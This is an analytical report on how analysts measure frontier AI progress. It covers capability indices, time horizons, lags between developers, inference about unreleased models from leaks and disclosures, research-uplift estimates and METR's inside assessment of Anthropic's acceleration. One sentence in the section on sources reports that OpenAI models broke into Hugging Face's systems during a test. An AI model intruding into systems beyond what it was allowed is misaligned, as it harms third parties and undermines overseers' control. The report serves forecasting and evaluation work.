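| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6, 12 August | 156.2 (154.5–158.3) | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, 13 August | 155.2 (153.5–157.2) | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2, 5 August | 155.2 (153.4–157.8) | 6.3 | 5.9 |

OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.5 Pro, was less than a point behind Claude Fable 5 and had come out seven weeks earlier, so the two companies were effectively level. The other six companies were about four to six months behind, and their intervals overlap too much to rank them reliably. The interval for Claude Fable 5 is 6.4 points wide, equal to five and a half months of progress.

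Leads at the top of the ECI are short in comparison. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023, but that the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. Three months corresponds to about 3.5 points, well within the uncertainty in a single model's score.

Scores also change when Epoch AI adds results and fits the equation again. Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2 in an early 2026 version but slightly behind in the September version. The gap between them shifted by the equivalent of nearly two months, though neither model had changed. In another version, Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and GLM-5.2 scored 152.7, which reduces the GLM-5.2 lag calculated from the trend from 9 months to 7. The lag calculated from release dates hardly changes, because Gemini 3 Pro is still the first model to pass GLM-5.2's score.

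Neither method corrects for what a company has chosen to release. Gemini 3.7 Flash is one of Google's smaller, cheaper models, and Google has since released Gemini 4. A developer's lag tends to grow between releases and drop suddenly with each new model, so estimates made the week before and the week after a release could differ by several months.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Estimates of the lag for open-weight models differ by a factor of about three. An analysis of 17 benchmarks in spring 2026 put the lag at 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret, but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), which uses "open-source" to mean open-weight, put it at 3.4 months.

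Both used the date-based method. The first chose thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each one. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 crossed several of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. About 110 crossings were usable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* used a single index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, on which GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier.

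The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. The same method applied to the same model gives 6.9 months on the ECI. GLM-5.2 is level with GPT-5.4 on Artificial Analysis's index but 4.5 points below it on the ECI. The two indices combine different benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 evidently does better on the ones Artificial Analysis uses.

The two indexes also show opposite trends. On Artificial Analysis's index, the lag was 9.8 months when DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024 and has since shrunk to 3.4. On the ECI, DeepSeek-V3 was 3.4 months behind, and the lag has since doubled. However, DeepSeek-V3's interval includes 7.5 months, so the lag may have changed little. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the lag had also grown since January 2025, on both private and public benchmarks.

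The difference between private and public benchmarks probably comes from what the models were trained on. Public questions spread across the internet, and a developer that does not filter them out carefully will train its model on some of the answers. A developer can also tune its model to a public benchmark to raise the score. If developers of open-weight models do more of this, public benchmarks understate their lag.

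But the figure for private benchmarks may be too high. To keep their questions secret, testers often run a Chinese developer's model through another company's service instead of the developer's own, and that company's copy may have faults that lower the score. Testers also tend to run more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models have more chances to cross a threshold early by luck. Some private benchmarks are also not entirely private. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and had access to questions from it, which could have raised the scores of closed models.

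The best open-weight models were probably between three and ten months behind in mid-2026, and closer to ten on unfamiliar problems. The lag could be larger in ordinary use, since the big closed developers have more business customers and learn more from how people use their models. This is only a guess, because none of these benchmarks measures ordinary use.

### How scores go wrong

A benchmark is *saturated* when models get nearly everything right, and this hides real differences between them. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are 12 ECI points apart, or more than ten months of progress at the recent rate, but they differ by less than one percentage point on the easy benchmark in the worked example above. Most benchmarks contain a few questions with wrong reference answers, and those alone could produce a difference of that size.

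New benchmarks have the opposite problem. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the scores give little evidence of how hard the benchmark is, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones.

Developers can distort the scores without cheating. Tasks with checkable answers suit reinforcement learning and are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks. A developer that trains on many such tasks will therefore improve its scores faster than its models' general usefulness. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to coaching a student for a university entrance exam. If two developers train this way to different degrees, some of the gap between their scores will reflect that difference in training rather than a difference in general usefulness.

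The amount of computing a model is allowed to use on each answer can matter more than which company made it. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on the same day, and Pro, which uses more computing per answer, scores 3 points higher. GPT-5.5 Instant, released two weeks later and designed to reply quickly, scores 15 points lower than GPT-5.5, a gap equal to 13 months of progress at the recent rate. An analyst should therefore consistently compare either each developer's strongest setting or models at equal cost.

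Results also depend on the *scaffold*, the software that lets a model use tools, run programs and make several attempts. Epoch AI uses a consistent set-up for the benchmarks it runs itself, but the ECI also includes outside results that do not all use the same scaffold. On ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, the American government's testing centre CAISI reportedly measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 63% and GPT-5.5 at 79%, while the official results were about 69% and 85%. The gap between the models is 16 points in both sets of results, but an analyst who took one model's score from each set would get a gap of either 10 or 22 points.

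### Whether the scores carry over to real work

Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and grades the results by the standard it expects of its staff. Models have to find the relevant background and use ordinary tools, which most benchmarks don't require. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%.

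A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including those companies' newest. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the ECI, which would put the lag between the companies at about zero. In Hong's results, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, so Anthropic's model was clearly better at this particular work. Nobody can convert the 17-point gap into months, because there is no long record of how scores on this test rise over time.

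None of the six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which would be a serious handicap for a system directing its own research.

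The test covers the work of one small research institute, and Epoch AI's staff decide what counts as good work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) got a different ranking in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, which tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, biology and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first despite its weakness at software engineering. Together, these results support the view that OpenAI and Anthropic are close overall but differ considerably by type of work.

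Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a harsher criticism, which concerns the absolute length of the time horizons extrapolated from the ECI. At an 80% success rate, these horizons were 33 times as long as the figure OpenAI has published for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's equivalent. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 equals about a year and a half of progress.

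That estimate is rough. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, while an employee's tasks often depend on knowledge of the company and on what colleagues want. The companies may also define a task's length or success differently from METR. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to read "27 hours" as the length of job a manager could hand to a model. The gap matters less for comparisons between developers, since all their models face the same difficulty.

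### Why measurement is getting harder

Good tests are running out as models become more capable. Kinniment and colleagues report that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Once models do a task as well as people, the time people take is no longer a good measure of its difficulty.

Judgement is harder to test than coding. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are closer to a research director's work than coding is, and progress on them would probably matter more for a forecast of automated AI research than another doubling of the time horizon on software tasks. But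 METR's staff have to read and grade the results themselves, and they may disagree.

Long tasks are expensive even when a computer can mark them. If four engineers each spend 27 hours on one task, METR has to pay for 108 hours of skilled work to estimate how long that task takes people, and it needs dozens of such tasks to narrow its intervals. METR already says it may skip some releases or measure them late because its capacity is limited. If the best models' horizons keep doubling at the current rate, METR would need tasks twice as long within four months to match them.

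## Inferring unreleased models and research from disclosures, staff accounts and leaks

Test results describe developers' released models, which are rarely their best. Before selling a finished model, a developer has to test it for safety, make it cheap enough to run and build it into products. It may also withhold a model it considers too dangerous, or keep one for research only. A forecaster who looks only at released models will therefore tend to underestimate how close the developer is to AGI.

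### How long developers hold models back

One way to estimate the gap is from past delays. Each gap in the table starts at the earliest date at which public evidence shows that the model existed.

| Model | Evidence that it existed | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o3 | OpenAI announced it on 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
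| Claude Mythos Preview | METR tested it in March 2026 | 9 June 2026 (its successor, Mythos 5) | 10 to 14 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI had published its mathematical results by 1 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | At least 33 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Its name appeared in users' records on 31 October 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 17 days |

Only GPT-4's gap starts at the end of training, a date OpenAI disclosed in the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. The other gaps start when outsiders first heard of the model, which had already existed for some time, so they are minimums. The apparent fall from seven months to 17 days therefore doesn't show that developers now release models faster.

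Analysts can use the trends for released models to convert a release delay into a capability gap. Suppose a developer has just released a model that scores 166 on the ECI, as GPT-6 Astra did, and its best internal model is one to four months ahead. At 14 points a year, the internal model would score between 167 and 171. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, its horizon would be 1.2 to 2.2 times as long as the released model's. Moonshot and Google DeepMind trailed the leader by about four months in September 2026, so a company that releases its models promptly can look level with one whose internal models are well ahead.

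Competition roughly limits how long a developer can keep a much better model unreleased. A company that does so for a year will lose customers, so a delay that long is unlikely unless the model is dangerous or very expensive to run. Computing capacity also limits what a developer could be hiding, since it can't have trained a model without enough chips.

Past delays can also mislead. The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 differed from the one it had previewed in December 2024. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the preview scored 76% at its cheaper setting, while the released model scored about 53% at medium effort. Other models never reach customers, so a list of past releases omits them. The Decoder reported that when an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, the company had no plans to release it or anything similar in the coming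 months.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but limited access to it because it was good at finding security holes in software. METR had tested the model in March and estimated its 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. This was near the limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure. Claude Opus 4.6, which was already available to customers, had a horizon of about 12 hours and an even wider interval, so METR's estimates could not establish how large the gap between the two models was.

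Anthropic's internal version of the ECI was more informative. On its graph, Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, scores about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. At the company's earlier rate of about 15.6 points a year, that eight-point gap is about six months of progress. Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which was back on the earlier trend line. An outsider who followed only the released Claude models would have seen no acceleration.

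Outsiders could estimate Claude Mythos's time horizon before METR published its result. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, fitted a line relating general capability scores to METR's time horizons and predicted 16 hours. A steeper reading of Anthropic's graph, in which two months brought 8.6 months' worth of progress, gives 87 hours if horizons double every three months. METR reported at least 16 hours, with an interval that includes 16 but excludes 87. Because METR's figure is a minimum, it supports Donahue's prediction less strongly than an exact match would.

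Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos Preview was also a claim about the model's capability, which sceptics thought the company was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released that same spring, performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. If the benchmarks are a fair guide, Mythos Preview put Anthropic weeks ahead of its rivals in cybersecurity, though the model was much further ahead of Anthropic's own released models.

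### The model behind OpenAI's mathematics papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they fall into 372 families of results, and that the same model produced OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The model must therefore have existed by September. One manuscript is dated 18 September in its file name, 15 days after the release of GPT-6 Astra.

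Proofs are unusually good evidence about a hidden model because mathematicians can check them without access to it. Many of the proofs in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That is a tiny share, though some errors in the unverified papers will probably take longer to find.

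OpenAI also disclosed that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced a publishable result on roughly 9% of them. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, and each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing on average. Mathematicians therefore cannot have guided the model through most of the work, and the results cannot all have been very expensive.

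An earlier release was harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits ten results to "an internal version of Astra" and puts the total cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. But in its announcement, OpenAI left out how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve. Solving ten of 20 problems would indicate a much stronger model than solving ten of 10,000.

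An independent challenge avoids this problem. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set First Proof, a challenge of ten unpublished research problems with a one-week deadline. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that the company's chief scientist first claimed six solutions, then lowered the count to at least five.

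These results don't establish how good the hidden model is at anything else. The model behind the October papers could have been a new generation, or an existing model with more time to think. A new generation would probably be better at programming and research too, whereas extra thinking time might help mainly with problems like these. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* later reported a broad set of scores for the model behind the August results, including computer use and office work, but there was no comparable list for the October model.

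### What each kind of source can support

Documents that carry legal liability are the strongest sources, but they cover only certain subjects. An American company that sells shares to the public is liable for a materially false statement in its registration documents, even if the mistake was honest. Companies selling shares to the public for the first time don't get the legal protection that other listed companies have for their forecasts. Investors care about spending, customers and contracts, so these documents are good evidence on computing capacity but seldom describe an unreleased model.

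Court records can reveal facts that a developer would not have volunteered. In June 2025, a judge ruling on a lawsuit by authors against Anthropic wrote that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and had bought and scanned millions of printed ones. The ruling was firm evidence about Anthropic's training data, but it came years after the downloads.

Three newer sets of rules concern AI directly:

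- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.
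- New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and which was due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident.
- The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories document each model's size and training compute for the authorities, and send the AI Office a safety report on the most powerful models.

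Under these rules, outsiders mostly see the published frameworks and model reports. California keeps incident reports and internal-use summaries out of its public records, and the EU's figures on size and compute go to regulators. SB 53 makes it unlawful for a frontier developer to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, so the published documents deserve more trust than a blog post on the same subject.

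The other sources are in rough order of reliability in the table.

| Source | What it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| System cards and risk reports | That a model exists, how it scored, and sometimes how staff use it | The developer chooses the tests and the wording |
| Statements by named staff | That something better exists, and roughly in what field | Staff have an interest in their employer's success and may know only their own team's work |
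| Job adverts | Which kinds of work a developer plans to expand, and where | The company may never fill the post |
| Departures | That a team has lost people | The reasons are usually private |
| Press leaks | Specific figures and dates | Readers can't judge an unnamed source's access or motives |
| Rumour | Where to look for better evidence | Nobody can trace its origin |

Safety documents sometimes reveal an unreleased model by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test. The report mentioned "an even more capable pre-release model" alongside GPT-5.6 Sol. Gizmodo asked OpenAI how this model was related to Astra and got no reply. Other disclosures are more deliberate, such as the sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on internal deployment and on the model's ability to improve AI.

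Staff statements are most useful when they are specific. After the 2025 olympiad result, an OpenAI researcher wrote in a post, quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, that people at a frontier laboratory "usually know where frontier capabilities are months before anyone else". This is consistent with the delays above. But the researcher also wrote that the result had surprised many researchers at OpenAI, so even an honest insider may not know what the company's best model can do.

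Leaks often reveal real projects but misjudge their importance. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI staff had warned their board about a discovery called Q\*, which could solve primary-school maths problems. Some readers thought AGI was near. The project was real, and later press reports linked it to the reasoning model o1. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and it was an important advance but a long way from AGI.

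Outsiders can also collect some data themselves. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose measures of how far AI is automating AI research. They suggest that independent groups start with two they can estimate from public sources, the number of researchers at a company and how it divides its computing. If a developer's research staff stopped growing while its output kept rising, that would be a sign of automation, though a weak one by itself. Chan and colleagues expect companies to share some of the other measures only with auditors or governments, for commercial or privacy reasons.

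### Grading the source and the claim separately

Military intelligence analysts grade a report's source and its claim separately, because a source's reliability does not determine whether a particular claim is true. In their system, often called the Admiralty code, the source gets a letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if nobody can judge its reliability. The claim gets a number from 1 (confirmed by independent sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if nobody can judge its accuracy.

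When an analyst grades a claim about an AI developer, the letter for the source should depend on whether the source could know the fact, how often it has been right, and what it gains if people believe the claim. The number for the claim should depend on whether anyone else has independently confirmed it and whether it fits what analysts already know, such as the developer's computing capacity. Ten articles that repeat one screenshot count as one source. The analyst should also grade the original claim separately from what others infer from it, as DeepSeek's case shows.

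In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had taken 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that came to $5.576 million. DeepSeek stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and many commentators concluded that a Chinese start-up had matched the American leaders for under $6 million. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

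Anyone could have checked the original figure. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the standard formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To do that in the 2.664 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported for pre-training, the chips would have had to run at about 35% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, or 17% in 8-bit, which DeepSeek used for much of the work. Both rates are believable. DeepSeek had an interest in looking efficient, but its report was detailed and its model could be inspected, so a grade of B2 (usually reliable, probably true) would have been fair.

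The popular inference deserved a 5 because DeepSeek's own report contradicted it. Denain and Wu later estimated the share of research computing spending that went to final training runs at Z.ai and MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was similar, its $5.6 million final run would imply $25 million to $45 million of research computing in total. Commercial analysts estimated that DeepSeek had spent far more than that on its servers. In September 2025, DeepSeek disclosed in *Nature* that the additional training for R1 had cost only $294,000. The narrow claim about the final run's cost has held up well, but it never covered the cost of building a frontier developer.

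OpenAI's claims about the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős show why the two grades should be separate. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that a model had solved ten of them. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the standard list of these problems, pointed out within days that the model had found solutions already in print. Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) recounts how, seven months later, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946, and Bloom put his name to a paper verifying the disproof. OpenAI was the source both times. An analyst might well have lowered its letter grade after the October mistake, but Bloom's verification was enough to give the second claim a 1.

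A more recent leak came from ordinary users. 凤凰网's *OpenAI GPT 6.2 Astra疑似灰测* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reported that people had found the label "gpt-6.2-astra" in their usage records for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In one user's records, 19.8% of requests had gone to the new model, and other people's screenshots showed different shares. OpenAI had not confirmed any of this. The people posting were mostly unknown (F), but several had apparently seen the label independently, so the claim that such a model existed deserved a 2. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* confirmed the name on 17 November, 75 days after the previous Astra, according to 钛媒体's *GPT-6.2 Astra终于上线，从PPT做到发动机*.

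Other claims circulating that week were weaker. According to one account, two more code names had briefly appeared in a list of OpenAI's models, and people disputed whether some demonstration videos were genuine. OpenAI had just published a score of 0.875 for a "newer internal model" on an engineering design test, where GPT-6 Astra scored 0.594. The score was better evidence than the videos, but it didn't establish that this internal model was GPT-6.2 Astra, so treating them as the same model would have been a guess.

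### Working out research speed from code output

Developers also say how much AI speeds up their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to its shared codebase as in 2024. Elsewhere the paper gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, but 2024 makes more sense because output was flat until then and rose during 2025. Anthropic warns that the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

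Anthropic had reasons to want a high count. It was preparing to sell shares, and Fortune (2026) notes that the company was also urging the industry to pause development. Rapid automation would help to justify both a high share price and a pause. Still, Anthropic can count its own code accurately, so the main uncertainty is what the count implies.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work this out. He gives the conclusions as his own and says that others at METR disagree. He begins with a standard economic formula in which research output depends on both coding and everything else a researcher does:

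Research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI, which Kwa takes to be half. If code output rises eightfold and other work doesn't change, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83. This is *serial* uplift, meaning AI helps as much as if every researcher did everything 2.83 times as fast.

The formula assumes a particular relationship between coding and other work. If the two are poor substitutes, extra code adds little without more ideas and analysis. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation with a more general formula that includes the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well one can replace the other. Each row of the table is consistent with eight times as much code.

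| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (the simple formula) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The answer hardly changes because researchers would adjust how they spend their time. If extra code were worth little, they would spend less time coding, and their code output could have risen eightfold only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would free many hours for other work. If extra code were very valuable, they would code nearly all day, and a smaller speed-up would be enough. The close agreement is partly luck, since the effects cancel best when code output rises about 7.4-fold.

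Kwa then allowed for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, which reduced the uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. At Kwa's central figure of 1.83, Anthropic's eightfold rise becomes 4.4-fold and the uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08.

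However, wordiness probably can't explain most of the rise. Code per person went from 2.5 times the baseline at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and then to 8. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and Kwa has the impression that the newer models are not much wordier.

It is harder to know how much of the new code matters. People now build dashboards and other tools they would never have bothered to write by hand, perhaps partly because it is fun. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush objected that the argument fails if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value. The real increase would then be about 2.7-fold, and the simple formula would give an uplift of 1.6. Much of Anthropic's code presumably also goes into customer products, which earn money but don't speed up research.

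Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, assuming that AI helps only with code. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as productive, his simple estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. An uplift of at least 1.5 seems likely, but an estimate as precise as 2.5 relies on assumptions that can't be tested without Anthropic's internal data.

Turning uplift into AI R&D acceleration adds a larger uncertainty. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress depends on labour to the power of 0.55 and computing to the power of 0.45. An uplift of 2.5 would then speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.7, compared with only 1.3 under the assumptions in Cotra's worked example. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.5 by Greenblatt's formula and about 10 by Cotra's estimate, while Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview implies about 40. Two analysts who agreed on the uplift at Anthropic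 could therefore still disagree about whether the company had passed its own threshold, a question that METR later examined with inside access.

### Why self-reported uplift misleads

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

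Workers' estimates of how much AI helps them depend on whether they are asked about speed or value. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, asking how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more their work was worth to their team with it (value). The median was 3x for speed but between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the wording. Value is the better measure for estimating research progress, because a researcher who uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week may have built something that hardly matters.

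Even the value figures may be too high. METR examined seven people who had claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see the finished work of only two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they knew about earlier research on this kind of error. Enthusiasts may also be overrepresented in the sample, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

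That earlier research was an experiment with 16 experienced open-source developers in the first half of 2025. METR randomly decided, task by task, whether they could use AI. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it (interval 2% to 39%). People in the 2026 survey, looking back, thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. The people and tasks differed, but the contrast is a good reason to be cautious about such self-reports.

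The slowdown finding is out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first experiment finished tasks 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and new recruits finished 4% faster (interval from 15% faster to 9% slower).

METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, probably the ones where AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Participants who ran several AI agents at once struggled to record how long each task took.

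So surveys probably exaggerate uplift, while the best experiment probably underestimates it. Neither covered the people who might benefit most, staff at a frontier developer who use its unreleased models.

### Legal and ethical limits

Most people who know about an unreleased model have signed confidentiality agreements and can be fired or sued for talking about it. OpenAI also once threatened to cancel departing employees' shares unless they promised never to criticise the company. Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, refused to sign when he left OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI dropped the requirement after journalists reported it.

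Under American trade secret law, a company can also sue a group that publishes a secret knowing that its source had a duty to keep it confidential. Developers protect training methods and model designs as trade secrets, and a small non-profit could struggle to pay for its defence even if it won.

Whistleblower laws offer limited protection. SB 53 protects staff who work on serious safety risks from punishment by developers if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It doesn't protect an engineer who tells a forecasting group how well the next model scored. Removing the engineer's name may not help either, because an exact score or date can narrow the source to the few people who knew it. A range would often be just as useful for the forecast and put the engineer at less risk.

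## Checking an outside estimate against inside access: METR at Anthropic in 2026

Kwa had to estimate the research speed-up at Anthropic from a published count of code. Soon afterwards, some of his colleagues at METR examined the company's internal records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a *high-access assessment*, in which a developer lets an independent group see internal data and interview staff. It addresses how fast a developer is progressing overall and how much of that speed comes from AI, both of which are especially hard for outsiders to measure.

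### What METR could see

Anthropic invited METR to do the work, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, a little over eleven weeks, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR's own list of the material, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also includes measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and its forecasts for a future model.

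METR got more access than it had expected, but the access had limits. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

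METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed this person's work.

An ordinary pre-release evaluation involves much less access. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten working days to run a few of its own tests. Anthropic could edit METR's summary of this evaluation, whereas METR kept control of its methods and conclusions in the high-access assessment.

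### About twice the earlier pace

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The table gives the estimates behind this conclusion, including those based on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Basis | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
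| METR's overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

In the main analysis, Anthropic's models improved about 1.9 times as fast in the year from October 2025 as they had before. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of forum posts about METR's graph, gives the recent trend as 29 points a year. Dividing that by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15 points a year, close to the 15.6 implied by Anthropic's graph in its April announcement of Mythos Preview.

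The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. One assumption is how a benchmark's questions are spread between easy and hard. Changing it can stretch or compress the top of the scale relative to the bottom, which makes recent progress look faster or slower. Under METR's alternative assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the scores alone are not enough to choose between them.

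METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included every developer's models, and it offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In that case, the competitors' scores are a poorer guide to real capability, and 1.9 may be the better estimate for Anthropic.

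The acceleration factor also depends on the baseline. Anthropic made relatively slow progress for a while before late 2025, so a return to its normal pace would look like acceleration. If the slow period lowered the measured baseline to a fifth below the company's normal rate, for example, the true factor would be about 1.5 instead of 1.9.

AECI also has problems with what it measures. Anthropic's models now get nearly everything right on a growing number of AECI's benchmarks. All of METR's figures concern tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, and METR is uncertain how far the gains extend to broader work. For instance, choosing which experiment to run next is part of research but hard to grade.

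### Ruling out compute and crediting AI

A developer can speed up its models' improvement without any help from AI by increasing training compute faster. In Cotra's simplified example, compute and software each contribute half of progress, so compute alone could double the pace only if its contribution tripled. Epoch AI estimates that compute already grows about fivefold a year. Tripling its contribution would therefore require growth of 5 × 5 × 5, or 125-fold a year. Anthropic's total computing capacity grew less than sixfold in 2025, so even outsiders could reject compute as the whole explanation for a lasting doubling.

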